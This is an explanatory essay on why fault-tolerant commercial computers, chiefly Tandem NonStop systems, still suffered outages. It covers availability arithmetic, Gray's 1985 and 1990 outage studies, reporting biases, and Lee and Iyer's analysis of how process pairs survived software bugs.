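# Causes of outages in fault-tolerant commercial computer systems

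## Redundancy, failure rates and how outages are counted

A fault-tolerant computer has duplicate parts so that it keeps working when one of them breaks. The first such machines were expensive, specialized systems for jobs like telephone switching. In the 1970s Tandem Computers began selling one to ordinary businesses for work in which every minute of lost service costs money. Engineers who later studied why these machines still stopped found that broken hardware was a minor cause. Most outages came from software and from the people who ran, repaired and reconfigured the systems. Operators of telephone networks and cloud services have since kept similar records of their own outages.

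In this field, a fault is a defect or mistake that can cause a failure, whether or not it ever does, such as a stuck circuit, a less-than sign where the program needed less-than-or-equal, or a wrong command. A failure occurs when a component or system departs from its specified behaviour. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) point out in *Principles of Computer System Design* that whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on which level of the system is being described. The failure of a disc is a fault in the computer that contains it, and it causes the computer to fail only if nothing masks it. An outage is a failure that users notice because the service stops or is badly degraded. A large system can lose components every week without an outage, so outage statistics omit the failures that users never noticed.

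Two averages describe how often a system fails and how long it stays down. MTBF is the mean time between failures. MTTR, the mean time to repair, runs from a failure until the component works again. Together they give availability, the share of time in which the system delivers its service:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Strictly, mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system runs before it fails, and mean time between failures (MTBF) is MTTF plus the average repair time. When a machine runs for years and repairs take hours, the difference hardly matters, and engineers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

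*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), a Tandem technical report, describes a typical ninety-minute outage on conventional machines, which failed about once every two weeks. The operator spent the first eight minutes noticing the problem and saving the machine's state for later study. The operating system and the database were running again by minute 17. Reconnecting a large network of terminals took most of the next hour, and users needed another twenty minutes to resume their work. This gives an availability of 99.6%, which sounds better than it is. The percentage also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. A system with 99.9% availability can be down for nearly a minute and a half every day, or for eight hours once a year.

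MTBF can be misread as the time a single system will last. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a disc with an advertised MTBF of 300,000 hours, about 34 years, but an expected working life of five years. A manufacturer can get the larger number by running 1,000 discs for 3,000 hours and counting ten failures. It is the inverse of the failure rate for discs that have not begun to wear out, and no single disc will last that long. The MTBFs of decades or centuries in outage studies also describe fleets. A thousand systems with an MTBF of fifty years produce about twenty failures a year.

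### A Tandem system

Before Tandem, manufacturers who wanted continuous service joined ordinary computers with an added switch. Katzman (1977) noted in *The Tandem 16* that a failed power supply in the switch took down the entire system. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure. Tandem's designers wanted a machine that would keep running through any single fault and that technicians could repair while it ran.

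*A NonStop Kernel* (Bartlett, 1981) describes a Tandem system as having two to sixteen processors, each with its own memory, power supply, backup battery and input-output channel. Two separate buses, or data paths, linked all the processors. Each controller, the circuitry that runs discs or terminals, was connected to two processors and drew current from two power supplies at once, so it kept running without interruption if one supply failed. Software could write the same data to a second, "mirrored" disc. A technician could swap a power supply in under five minutes without tools.

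Spare parts help only if the system detects failures quickly. Tandem therefore made its modules fail-fast, so that a module stops as soon as it detects an error instead of continuing with wrong results. To detect processors that failed without any signal, every processor sent a short message over both buses to every other processor once a second. Every two seconds, each processor checked that it had received messages from all the others, and it treated any that had sent none as down.

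GUARDIAN, Tandem's operating system, applied the same scheme to programs. Each critical service ran as a process pair, two copies of one program on different processors. Only the primary did the work, and it sent the backup checkpoints, messages containing what the backup would need to take over. For example, when a program asked the pair in charge of a disc to add a record, the primary checked that the record did not already exist, sent the request and the new data to the backup, wrote to the disc, and sent the backup the result. If the primary's processor failed partway through, the message system switched to the backup, which had the same name, and the request was sent again. A sequence number on the request prevented the record from being added twice. If the work was already complete, the backup returned the saved result.

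Gray compared several designs for such pairs. Two processors can execute identical instructions in lockstep, which handles hardware failures well, but both copies hit any programming error at the same moment. Checkpointing handles software faults better, because many of them (Gray's "Heisenbugs") disappear when the backup retries the operation, but programmers found checkpoints hard to write. Gray preferred a backup that starts with no record of the work in progress, combined with transactions, which are groups of updates that take effect completely or not at all. The system undoes the failed primary's unfinished work and starts it again. He saw little point in a third copy, because other parts of the system, including the operators, were already orders of magnitude less reliable than a pair.

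### The arithmetic of a repaired pair

How much does a second copy add? Take first the case in which nobody repairs anything. Suppose that a copy lasts one year on average, that copies fail independently, and that an old copy is no more likely to fail than a new one. With two copies running, the first failure comes after half a year on average. The survivor then lasts another year, for a total of 1.5. A third copy adds four months to the total and a tenth adds about five weeks. In general, N copies last

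1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

times as long as one, a sum that Saltzer and Kaashoek derive and that grows only with the logarithm of N. Ten copies last 2.9 years. To last ten years takes more than 12,000.

The result is worse if the system needs a majority of its copies to be working. The same textbook gives the example of an aircraft that can fly on any two of its three engines, each with an MTTF of 6,000 hours. The first engine fails after 2,000 hours on average and one of the other two after 3,000 more, so the aircraft lasts an average of 5,000 hours, less than a single engine would. The spare engine is still worth having on a short flight, where a second failure is very unlikely.

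Repair changes the result completely. With two copies running, first failures arrive at a rate of 2/MTTF. Each leaves the survivor alone for a time MTTR, and the chance that the survivor also fails in that time is about MTTR/MTTF. Multiplying the two gives the rate of double failures, and inverting that rate gives the mean time to one:

MTTF of a repaired pair = MTTF² / (2 × MTTR)

If each copy lasts a year on average and a failed copy is repaired in a day, the pair lasts about 183 years on average, compared with 1.5 years without repair. Halving the repair time doubles the pair's average life. The imaginary aircraft's MTTF would rise from 5,000 hours to 6 million if a mechanic could replace an engine in flight in one hour.

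Gray used nearly these numbers for a pair of mirrored discs. Each disc had a rated MTBF above 10,000 hours, or about one hard fault a year, and a "very leisurely" repair time of 24 hours. He put the MTBF of the pair at over 1,000 years, but the formula gives only 183 years for one fault a year and 238 for 10,000 hours. Reaching 1,000 years would take a repair time of about four and a half hours or a disc MTBF of some 20,500 hours. Gray's field data fall between the formula's results and his estimate. In 100 million disc-hours he counted 19 failures of both discs in a pair, or 7 once he left out products with early defects. If nearly all the discs ran in pairs, the MTBF of a pair was roughly 300 to 800 years, and even the lower figure is hundreds of times the rated MTBF of one disc.

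The formula multiplies two probabilities, so it holds only if the copies fail independently, meaning that the first failure doesn't change the chance of the second. Gray conceded that in practice "failures are not quite independent". Saltzer and Kaashoek calculate a figure of 3,650 years for data on three discs, then list reasons not to believe it. Discs from one vendor can share a manufacturing fault, an earthquake can damage all the discs in a room, and a repairer may replace the wrong disc or forget to copy the data onto the new one.

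Northwest Airlines paid its telephone company extra for a backup to every link from its flight-dispatching computer, but the main and backup lines ran through the same conduit. In March 2000 a contractor boring a tunnel in Minnesota cut through it, and all the links failed together. The airline cancelled about 125 flights. Faster repair does little to prevent this kind of outage, because if a shared cause disables both lines once every fifty years on average, the pair cannot average more than fifty years before failing.

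### Naming a cause

Studies usually sort outages into four classes. Hardware covers broken components, and software covers programming errors in the vendor's or the customer's programs. Operations and maintenance covers operators' commands, repairs, installations and configuration changes, which are changes to the settings or data that control a system rather than to its program code. Environment covers power cuts, fire, flood and the loss of outside communication lines.

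Outages often belong to more than one class. Bartlett observed that operators and service staff often make their mistakes while responding to some other fault, when one slip can bring down the whole system. If one of two mirrored discs breaks and the technician unplugs the healthy one, for example, the outage results from both the hardware fault and the technician's mistake. Gray classed a failure as maintenance if it happened during online maintenance or while someone was adding hardware or software. Sometimes the technician had clearly typed a wrong command, but usually the evidence was circumstantial. The rule will therefore have counted some software faults as maintenance because they happened to surface during an installation. Gray also admitted to "several outrageous assumptions" and to reconciling contradictory accounts of the same events.

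Outage forms can force the choice of a single cause before any researcher sees the data. The US communications regulator, the FCC, has a form for telephone switch outages that requires one code from a numbered list. The list separates faulty software design from procedural error, and procedural errors by the telephone company from those by its suppliers. A mistake in a supplier's written instructions counts as a procedural error. If a bad manual, a hurried technician and a software bug all contributed to an outage, the person filling in the form can record only one of them.

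Saltzer and Kaashoek hold that a failure nearly always has several contributing causes, and they advise investigators to "keep digging". They cite the inquiry into the SOHO spacecraft, a solar observatory that controllers lost contact with in June 1998. The board found five direct causes: two software errors, a design feature that amplified one of them, a wrong diagnosis by the ground staff and a violated design assumption. It also found six indirect causes in design and operating procedures. A table that allows one cause per outage could list SOHO equally well under software or operations, so two studies with different rules can report different percentages for the same outages.

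### Share and rate

Percentages can mislead even when every outage is classified correctly. If better components cut hardware outages tenfold in a fleet of 1,000 systems and everything else stays the same, other causes will account for a larger share of outages without becoming more frequent.

| Cause | Outages per year, before | Share | Outages per year, after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 50 | 50% | 5 | 9% |
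| Software | 30 | 30% | 30 | 55% |
| Operations and maintenance | 15 | 15% | 15 | 27% |
| Environment | 5 | 5% | 5 | 9% |
| All causes | 100 | 100% | 55 | 100% |

Software's share of outages has risen from 30% to 55%, making it the leading cause, because outages from other causes have become rarer. Software still stops each system about once in 33 years, as it did before, while the average system now runs 18 years between outages instead of ten. To tell whether a class of fault has become more frequent, one has to divide the number of outages it caused by the years of operation in which they occurred. The software share of reported Tandem outages rose from 25% in the 1985 study to 62% in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990), but one cannot tell from those percentages alone whether the software deteriorated.

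Failure rates can also mislead because one kind of failure can hide another. Saltzer and Kaashoek imagine a computer with a hardware crash every two weeks and a software crash every six. The owner installs hardware that never fails and expects six weeks between crashes. However, the software bug always causes a crash two and a half weeks after a restart, and the old hardware usually crashed and restarted the machine before then. The new machine therefore crashes every two and a half weeks, and its software failure rate has more than doubled with no change to the program.

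Redundant copies protect a system against anything that disables them one at a time. Over a long life, this protection lasts only while someone keeps replacing the copies that fail. Anyone who relies on redundancy to make a system last therefore needs to know what has stopped redundant systems in practice, how often, and whether the copies failed together.

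## Outages reported by Tandem customers, 1985 and 1990

Jim Gray worked for Tandem, whose customers usually told the company when a fault of its own making had stopped their systems. For the 1985 report, Gray went through seven months of these accounts. He knew of no earlier study of why a commercial fault-tolerant system fails. The sample covered more than 2,000 systems and over 1,300 system-years, a system-year being one system running for one year. Customers reported 166 outages, including one fire and one flood, or one outage per system every 7.8 years. (Some copies of the report misprint this as 1.8 years, but 1,300 divided by 166 is 7.8.)

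Gray's breakdown covers 107 of the 166 outages. He excluded "infant mortality", his term for repeated trouble with a new product that still had bugs, and failures of discs that the customer had not duplicated. He put the infant failures at 30% of the total, or about 50, so the unduplicated discs account for perhaps nine. Excluding both makes sense for judging mature, fully duplicated systems, whose MTBF came to over 11 years. But all products start out new, and customers who bought the troublesome ones also lost service.

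Here is the breakdown of the 107. "Administration" is Gray's name for operations and maintenance, including configuration.

| Cause | Made up of | Share of outages | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Maintenance 25%, operations 9%, configuration 8% | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | Tandem's programs 21%, customers' applications 4% | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | Discs 7%, communications controllers 6%, tape 2%, power supplies 2%, central 1% | 18% | 73 years |
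| Environment | Power 9%, communications 3%, facilities 2% | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | | 3% | |
| All causes | | 102% (rounding) | 11 years |

Maintenance alone caused more outages than hardware failures did. The "central" hardware, presumably processors and memory, caused only one outage in the sample.

With only 107 outages, chance could have changed some of the ranking. If outages strike at random, the roughly 19 hardware outages are compatible with a long-run average of 11 to 30 per seven months. The roughly 27 software outages are compatible with 18 to 39, so the data can't show that software stops more systems than hardware does. Administration, with about 45 outages and a range of 33 to 60, is clearly ahead of both. The counts themselves are also inexact. Elsewhere in the report, Gray mentions 41 critical mistakes by administrators, which would be 38% of the outages rather than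 42%.

### How much the duplicate hardware absorbed

Nobody counted the hardware faults that caused no outage, so Gray estimated their number from the MTBFs of the individual devices. His estimate was about 50,000 for the sample, or 38 per system per year. Discs would account for about 10,000 of these, since they ran for a total of 100 million hours and had a rated MTBF of 10,000 hours.

Gray believed that customers reported about three quarters of the outages that hardware caused, so the true number was probably nearer 26 than 19. That would mean about one hardware fault in 1,900 interrupted service. Gray said more cautiously that fewer than one in a thousand did. The estimate depends on device ratings that may have been wrong, but even if there were only half as many faults, the duplicate parts would have absorbed all but about one in a thousand.

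There is no matching estimate for people, because Gray had no count of the commands operators typed or the boards they replaced. He was sure that they made many more mistakes than the few dozen that stopped a system, and he was amazed that "mere humans" made only one critical mistake every few decades. Operators may have seldom made mistakes, or they may have made them all the time while the machine tolerated nearly all of them. The remedy depends on which is true, since better training helps much more in the first case.

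Gray claimed that Tandem systems ran more than 500 times longer between failures than conventional computers. This holds if the MTBF was 11 years for Tandem systems and one week for conventional ones. But he also gave the conventional figure as two weeks, and he thought the Tandem figure was 3.8 years when unreported outages were included, which makes the factor about 100. He remarked that the causes of outages had about the same proportions in both kinds of machine. If duplicate hardware had only masked broken parts, it would have cut hardware outages and left the others unchanged. Outages from software and human mistakes must therefore have become rarer by a similar factor.

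This is partly because duplicate hardware prevents some human mistakes from causing outages. A technician who unplugs a healthy module does no harm as long as its partner is working. Customers who paid for such a machine may also have run it more carefully than most. Process pairs helped with software faults. People caused far fewer outages per year of operation on Tandem systems than on other computers, and all other causes of outages were also far less frequent. Administration's large share of the outages therefore does not mean that people were worse at running Tandem systems.

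### Outages that customers did not report

All the MTBFs in the table are too high because they are based only on outages reported to Tandem. Gray interviewed a sample of customers and concluded that about half of outages were reported. Four large customers who kept careful records averaged one outage every four years. This is consistent with Gray's estimate, since an MTBF of 7.8 years falls to 3.9 if half the outages are missing. However, four customers is a small sample, and companies that keep careful records may differ from the rest in other ways.

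Customers left out some kinds of outage more often than others, which skewed each cause's share of the total. Tandem heard about almost every outage it was to blame for, since the customer wanted the problem fixed. Operators who had brought down a system were less likely to tell Tandem about it. Customers also had little reason to report a power cut, or a bug in a program they had written themselves. Gray guessed that they reported only 30% of application faults, and correcting for this would raise software's share to about 30%. He presented the data "as though the reports were accurate".

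His estimates allow a fuller correction than the one he made. If half the outages are missing from this sample of 107 as well, the true number was 214. The number due to administration and environment is then what remains after subtracting the hardware and software outages, adjusted for his reporting rates, and the outages of unknown cause, left unadjusted.

| Cause | Reported outages | Portion reported | Estimated outages | Estimated share |
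|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 19 | 75% | 26 | 12% |
| Tandem's software | 22 | Nearly all | 22 | 10% |
| Customers' applications | 4 | 30% | 14 | 7% |
| Unknown | 3 | Not adjusted | 3 | 1% |
| Administration and environment | 60 | 40% (implied) | 149 | 70% |
| All causes | 107 | 50% | 214 | 100% |

The numbers are rough, and the 40% in the fifth row is only what the other guesses imply. Still, 40% is believable for the classes where Gray said the gaps were. Administration and environment rise from 56% of outages to about 70%, and all software falls from 25% to 17%. Software outages would also be more frequent than in the table, at one per system every 36 years instead of every 50. The unreported outages therefore strengthen the finding that people and surroundings stopped more systems than defective products did, but they don't show how the 149 outages divide between the two.

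The effect of power failures is the hardest to estimate. Gray put the MTBF of North American city power at two months. A Tandem system could lose power for more than four hours without losing data or the state of its connections, and it resumed almost at once when power returned, so customers seldom reported short power cuts. But the computer did no work while the power was off, and a user waiting at a terminal would have called that an outage. A site without emergency power would have had about six power cuts a year. If no site had had emergency power, the sample would include about 7,800 power cuts, but customers reported only about ten. Unless the four customers who kept careful records also left out short power cuts, many sites must have had generators, because those customers averaged four years between outages. An MTBF of 7.8 or even 3.8 years therefore applies to a customer with reliable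 power.

The reporting was biased against Tandem, because the company heard about its own faults and missed many of its customers'. The classification could have been biased in Tandem's favor, because some of the outages that Gray attributed to maintenance may have been caused by Tandem's bugs. If ten of the 27 maintenance outages were, software would have caused about 37 of the reported outages and administration 35, reversing their order. Including the unreported outages would still put administration ahead, unless nearly all of them were environmental.

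Later retellings drop these qualifications. Connect2NonStop's *System Outages* (2025), a column by an employee of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which now sells NonStop systems, repeats the 1985 percentages but relabels administration as human error. For the reason just given, that label is too strong for a class whose largest part is maintenance. The column also says that a hardware failure would not take a NonStop system down, although it attributes 18% of the outages to hardware. Its explanation of what counted as an outage is more useful. Tandem considered a system up only if both the operating system and the customer's application were running. A crash in a customer's own program was therefore an outage even when everything Tandem had supplied was working, and Gray thought customers mostly did not report outages of this kind.

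### Change it or leave it alone

Gray noticed that his data supported two contradictory pieces of advice. One was to install proven products and then leave them alone, because new and changing systems failed more often. Infant products had contributed about a third of all outages. Gray attributed a third of the remainder to maintenance, though the share reaches a third only if configuration is included (25% plus 8%). In total, about 86 of the original 166 outages involved a new product, a system that someone was working on, or a wrong combination of parts and programs.

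However, a Tandem study had found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs whose fixes customers had not installed. That suggests installing every fix as soon as it appears. Gray summed up the two lessons as "never change it and change it ASAP!" He reported that most customers thought change was the greater risk and relied on fault tolerance to protect them until the next major release.

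He warned that skipping preventive maintenance on hardware "may be good in the short term" but is disastrous in the long term. He also advised owners to install hardware fixes promptly, at a time when a mistake would do little damage. This advice agrees with the arithmetic of the repaired pair, which lasts only if someone promptly replaces failed parts.

For software, Gray repeated the Tandem study's recommendation to install a fix only if the bug is causing outages, and otherwise to wait for a major release and test it carefully in the setting where it will run. He thought software and hardware fixes were treated differently because software fixes outnumbered hardware fixes by several orders of magnitude. Each fix is another chance to make a mistake, and according to a study by Adams at IBM, most bugs are very unlikely to recur.

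One can check this advice against the report's own figures. Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug remained per thousand lines, which makes about 4,000 bugs. Together they stopped a system about once in 50 years, so the average bug would stop a given system about once in 200,000 years. Maintenance caused an outage once every 52 years by his count. He did not record how often people worked on each system, but if it was fifty times a year, one job in 2,600 caused an outage. Installing a fix for the average bug as a separate job would then be nearly eighty times as likely to cause an outage as leaving the bug in place for another year. A release that delivers hundreds of fixes in one job spreads that risk over all of them, but it also brings new code with new bugs.

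A few bugs, however, strike far more often than the rest, and vendors hear about those first. Again assuming fifty jobs a year, if the next release is a year away, a fix is worth installing at once if the bug would stop the system more often than once in 2,600 years. Most fixes aren't worth a job of their own, but a high percentage of outages came from known bugs because customers who put off all fixes also put off the few that were worth installing at once.

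Gray's rule does not specify whose outages count. If customers wait until a bug has stopped their own systems, each of 2,000 systems may have to go down once before its owner acts. Acting on outages elsewhere is much less disruptive, but somebody has to collect the reports and identify recurring bugs, and only the vendor hears from every customer. Averages over single systems also leave out the risk that one event will trigger the same bug in many systems at once. Such a bug may add very little to each system's yearly risk and still stop all of them on the same day.

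Gray's first priority was to avoid the dilemma by giving people less to do. He wanted systems that configured themselves and needed hardly any maintenance. Where a system still needed input from an operator, the interaction should be simple and consistent, and a wrong input should do no harm. His example was Tandem's newest disc, which had no scheduled maintenance and which technicians could install without special training.

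### The 1990 census

In the 1990 census, Gray attributed 62% of reported outages to software and 15% to system operations. He found that hardware and maintenance had become clearly more reliable, and concluded that hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer a major source of outages. In 1985 he had predicted that improved design and fewer connectors would make hardware more reliable, but warned that growing complexity was making software and administration less so.

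Software's share of outages rose from 25% in the 1985 table to 62%, which Gray attributed to the greater reliability of everything else. Better hardware and maintenance alone cannot explain the whole rise. If hardware and maintenance had stopped causing outages altogether and every other cause had continued at its old rate, 59 of every 100 outages in the 1985 table would remain, 25 of them from software, a share of 42%. For the share to reach 62%, either software outages became more frequent, or operations and the environment also improved a good deal, or the two studies classified outages differently.

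Differences in how outages were classified are at least part of the answer. Nørvåg (1999), in *An Introduction to Fault-Tolerant Systems*, took figures for the same period from a textbook by Gray and Andreas Reuter. In these figures, the hardware share of Tandem outages falls from 30% in 1985 to 10% in 1989, and the software share rises from 43% to over 60%. The 1985 figures are far above those in Gray's original table, which are 18% for hardware and 25% for software. The infant failures and unduplicated discs may explain some of the gap, since a count of all outages would include them. But even if all 59 excluded outages were restored and assigned to hardware or software, the two classes would make up only 63% of the 166, not 73%. So some outages must have been reclassified, or the later count covered a different set of reports.

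The difference probably comes partly from how software maintenance was classified. In 1985, Gray counted it under administration, along with hardware maintenance. Nørvåg's list of outage causes excludes software from maintenance and includes system configuration and the installation of new programs under operations. If the census used similar classes, its 15% for operations corresponds to the 1985 figures for operations and configuration, which total 17%, plus part of the 1985 maintenance class.

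The textbook figures are a fairer basis for the test because both years come from one series. If software outages stayed exactly as frequent while their share rose from 43% to 62%, the total outage rate must have fallen by about 30%. The MTBF of all Tandem systems would have risen from 7.8 years to about 11. Hardware outages would have fallen by 77% and all the remaining causes together by about 28%. These changes are plausible for a company whose hardware and maintenance had clearly improved. If hardware outages had instead stayed as frequent, software outages would have become more than four times as frequent and the overall MTBF would have dropped to 2.6 years, but Gray's finding about hardware rules this out. Software outages became more frequent only if hardware outages fell by less than 77%.

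According to Gray, the volume of code was growing by about 20% a year in 1985, and at that pace it would have doubled by 1989. If software outages were no more frequent in 1989, each line of code was causing about half as many as in 1985, though customers would not have noticed the improvement.

The census again relied on what customers reported. Gray allowed for missing operations and environmental outages and held that his conclusion about hardware survived. His conclusion holds if, as the earlier correction implied, customers reported 75% of hardware outages, all software outages and 40% of outages from operations and other causes. Under those assumptions, hardware's share stays at about 9%, software's drops from 62% to about 43%, and that of operations rises from 15% to 26%. Software remains the largest single cause but no longer accounts for most outages, so the 62% is best quoted as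 a share of reported outages.

### A second system at another site

Duplicating the entire system at a distant site can protect against events that duplicate parts inside one machine cannot, such as a flood in the building or a technician shutting down the whole machine. The second system keeps its own copy of the data, receives updates as they happen, and takes over if the first one stops. Nørvåg describes the combination of fail-fast modules, transactions and such system pairs as a way to survive software faults too, provided that most of them are Heisenbugs. Tandem later sold a product called RDF for keeping a duplicate database on another system. Connect2NonStop credits RDF and the batteries in the early machines with taking care of outages caused by the environment.

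A system pair can prevent an outage only if the cause does not affect both sites. Fire, flood, a local power cut and broken hardware normally affect only one. Together, environment and hardware made up 32% of the outages in the 1985 table. A pair could also prevent the 25% from maintenance if people work on one system at a time and wait to see that it runs properly before they touch the other. With separate staff at each site, a command that halts one system does not halt its partner. But the systems treat a command that deletes the wrong records as an ordinary update, so the second system deletes its copies too. A wrong setting that an administrator applies at both sites disables both. The owner also has twice as much equipment to maintain.

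Gray estimated an MTBF of 3.8 years for all outages. If each outage lasts ninety minutes, the formula for a repaired pair gives two such systems a mean time of 42,000 years before both are down together. But if one outage in twenty has a cause that stops both sites, the pair will fail about once every 76 years. Faster repair would hardly change that figure, but halving the number of shared causes would double it. The most obvious candidate for a shared cause is the software, because both sites run the same programs with the same bugs.

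## Why two copies of the same Tandem software often survived a bug

By Gray's estimate, several thousand bugs remained in Tandem's software, yet together they stopped a system only about once in fifty years. This is surprising because Tandem had built process pairs to deal with broken hardware, not bugs. Both halves of a pair ran the same program, with the same bugs, so a request that crashed the primary would be expected to crash the backup as soon as the backup tried it.

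### Heisenbugs and Bohrbugs

Gray conjectured in 1985 that most bugs in mature software depend on conditions that seldom occur twice in a row. He called such a bug a Heisenbug, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because looking for it may disturb those conditions enough to make it disappear. A Bohrbug, named after Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes a failure every time the program repeats the operation. Bohrbugs are therefore easy to find, and Gray thought that design reviews, testing and months of use by customers removed most of them. The remaining bugs appear only under unusual conditions, such as full storage, an overflowed counter, a momentary device fault, or a race condition, in which two programs reach the same data in an unplanned order. If the program restarts and tries again, the conditions have probably changed, so the operation will probably succeed.

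Gray did a small test of his own with error logs from Tandem's spooler, the program that queues work for printers. The spooler consisted of fail-fast processes, each with a partner that retried the work if the first one stopped. Gray counted 132 software faults in the logs from several dozen systems, and the partner failed too in only one of them. That is a survival rate above 99%, but it comes from a single program. The 132 faults are also occurrences, not distinct bugs, so one Heisenbug that occurred often could account for a large part of the 131 successes.

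Gray also cited MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system, which ran recovery routines after an error instead of switching to a second processor. About 90% of the faults in its system software had such a routine, and the routines kept the system going 76% of the time. Gray concluded that they multiplied the software MTBF by four, but that figure applies to faults that had a routine. Across all faults, about 68% were survivable, and the factor is closer to three. Iyer and Lee (1994), in *Software fault tolerance in computer operating systems*, reported a more modest benefit. The routines almost doubled MVS's fault tolerance, but the system still had nearly a 50% chance of failing when the error involved a critical job.

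If most of the remaining bugs are Heisenbugs, a second copy helps only when it runs under somewhat different conditions from the first. Copies in lockstep run under the same conditions, so they run out of storage or enter a race condition together, and a Heisenbug makes both fail, just as a Bohrbug would.

Tandem's loosely coupled processors exchanged messages, but each ran its own copy of GUARDIAN and its own mix of other programs. After a halt, the backup usually took over in about ten seconds, on a processor with a different amount of free memory and a different recent history. Gray also noted that a bug in the primary was less likely to corrupt the backup if the checkpoints described each change instead of copying the altered memory.

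### The problem reports of 1991

Lee and Iyer (1995) provided the better numbers Gray wanted in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*. They examined 200 problem reports from a little over four months of 1991, each describing a processor that had stopped, apparently because of a fault in GUARDIAN. Tandem's analysts had studied memory dumps from the halted processors, finding a software fault in 153 cases and suspecting one in another 26. The other 21 were mostly hardware or operating mistakes, such as a wrong entry in a table of hardware specifications. Some failures that halted more than one processor had produced two reports each, so the 179 software reports described 174 failures.

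Lee and Iyer set aside five of these failures, one that occurred during a restart and four that they could not classify. In 138 of the remaining 169 (82%), only one processor stopped and the rest of the system carried on. In the other 31, two or more processors stopped.

In one case, a difference in conditions may have saved the backup. A program that handled input and output requested a buffer, a piece of memory for holding data temporarily, from GUARDIAN. The processor was busy and no buffer was free. The buffer routine should have reported failure, but because of a bug it reported success. The program then used an address that had never been set and tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use, so GUARDIAN halted the processor. The backup took over on another processor and served the request without trouble. Lee and Iyer's best guess is that a buffer was free there, but they could not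 confirm it because technicians normally took memory dumps only from halted processors.

The kind of survival Gray had in mind was the most common, but it accounted for only 40 of the 138 single halts (29%). In those cases, Lee and Iyer found that the backup had repeated the work without triggering the bug again. In 28 more, the backup never had to repeat the work. For example, an operator ran a monitoring utility with a rarely used option. The utility contained a wrong constant and erased part of a table belonging to another program, and the processor halted soon afterwards. The utility had no backup, because a stopped processor does not need monitoring. All the other programs resumed elsewhere without the utility that had caused the halt, and only the operator's request was lost.

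In about 4% of the single halts, the damage was detected only after the task had finished. One program, for example, sent an extra byte with each data transfer. The receiving buffer usually had room for it, but when a message filled the buffer exactly, the extra byte overwrote a tag marking the buffer's end. The transfer still succeeded, and the primary reported it to the backup. When GUARDIAN later checked the tag and halted the processor, the backup already had the completed transfer and its memory was undamaged, so it didn't need to repeat the work. Late detection helped here, although fail-fast design calls for detecting errors at once. Lee and Iyer warn against relying on late detection because it also makes recovery and diagnosis harder.

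Another 22 single halts, or 16%, occurred on processors where the faulty program was running as a backup. The primary was unaffected, so these count as survivals, but a system without backups would not have had these failures. Keeping a backup up to date takes extra code, which had its own bugs. For the remaining 31% of single halts, the analysts either had not found the fault or had not recorded enough detail.

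Lee and Iyer gave several figures for how well process pairs tolerated software faults. They first removed the 28 failures in which nothing was retried, because the lost task did not survive, and then the 22 failures of backups, because the process pairs had caused them. In a footnote, they added a figure that allows for unreported failures. Experienced Tandem engineers agreed that customers did not report about 80% of software failures, and that most of the unreported ones were single halts. If the 169 reported failures were a fifth of the total, there were 845 failures, and with only 31 multiple halts among them, the system survived 96%.

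| Failures counted | Single halts | All failures | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that Lee and Iyer could classify | 138 | 169 | 82% |
| Without tasks that the backup did not repeat | 110 | 141 | 78% |
| Also without halts of backups | 88 | 119 | 74% |
| All, with estimated unreported failures | 814 | 845 | 96% |

The 96% figure is plausible, since customers whose systems kept running had little reason to write to the vendor, but it depends heavily on how many "most" means. If one in twenty unreported failures had stopped two processors, the figure would fall to 92%.

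None of these figures is the share of bugs that were Heisenbugs. The closest estimate uses only the failures in which the backup demonstrably faced the same situation. The backup succeeded in 40 of these and failed from the same fault in 17, a success rate of 70%, well below the spooler's 131 out of 132. Part of the gap probably exists because the spooler's log recorded every fault automatically, while the 1991 reports left out many halts that did no harm.

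### When both copies stopped

In 24 of the 31 multiple halts, the second processor to stop was running the failed program's backup. Lee and Iyer found the reason in 21 of these. In 17 the backup hit the same fault as the primary, and in four it hit a different fault while taking over. Only one of the 31 happened because two independent faults coincided, which is the kind of double failure that the formula for a repaired pair describes.

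A double halt did not always stop the whole system. The other processors could continue unless they needed something that only the two halted ones could reach, usually a set of discs. If both processors connected to the discs had stopped, programs on other processors lost access to their files, and those processors halted too. Operators then had to restart the entire system. This happened after 16 double halts and two severe single halts, so about one software failure in ten became an outage of the whole system.

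Many of these outages depended on which processors the failed program ran on. In 12 of the 18, the two copies of the failed program ran on the same two processors as the two copies of a separate program that controlled the discs. Lee and Iyer calculated that, even with no bugs fixed, placing the pairs on different processors could have prevented up to two thirds of the outages.

Gray dismissed the idea of adding a third copy because other parts of the system failed far more often, and Lee and Iyer's data give another reason to doubt it. In those 17 cases, the fault had already struck under two slightly different sets of conditions. A third processor given the same request might well have stopped too, though a further change in conditions might sometimes have let it succeed. A third copy would have been more likely to help in the four cases where a different fault struck during the takeover,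 and in the single coincidence. However, it would also need more code to keep the copies in step, and code of that kind had already caused 22 halts.

### Old faults that struck again

The 153 reports with a known cause came from 100 distinct faults. Tandem had diagnosed 57 of these faults before the period began. In total, 110 of the reports (72%) described a fault that somebody had reported before.

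A known fault can keep stopping systems because writing and testing a fix takes time, and some fixes don't work. Customers also put off installing fixes that require a planned outage. Lee and Iyer thought the most important reason was that customers who had not suffered from a fault hesitated to install its fix for fear of new problems. Gray had described this dilemma in 1985, and Lee and Iyer quantified it.

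A vendor can also be slow to supply fixes. *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor, 2011) describes what happens when a large software company announces a defect in a popular function. Customers who think it may affect them ask for a fix before the next regular package, and each may need a special version for its own release and hardware. Building and testing each version can take several days, so when many customers ask at once, they are left waiting with a publicly known defect still active on their systems.

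Lee and Iyer (1993), in *Faults, symptoms, and software fault tolerance in the Tandem GUARDIAN90 operating system*, found that in 70% of the groups of failures that shared a fault, the failures had identical characteristics. Support staff could therefore often have matched a new halt to a known fault from its symptoms.

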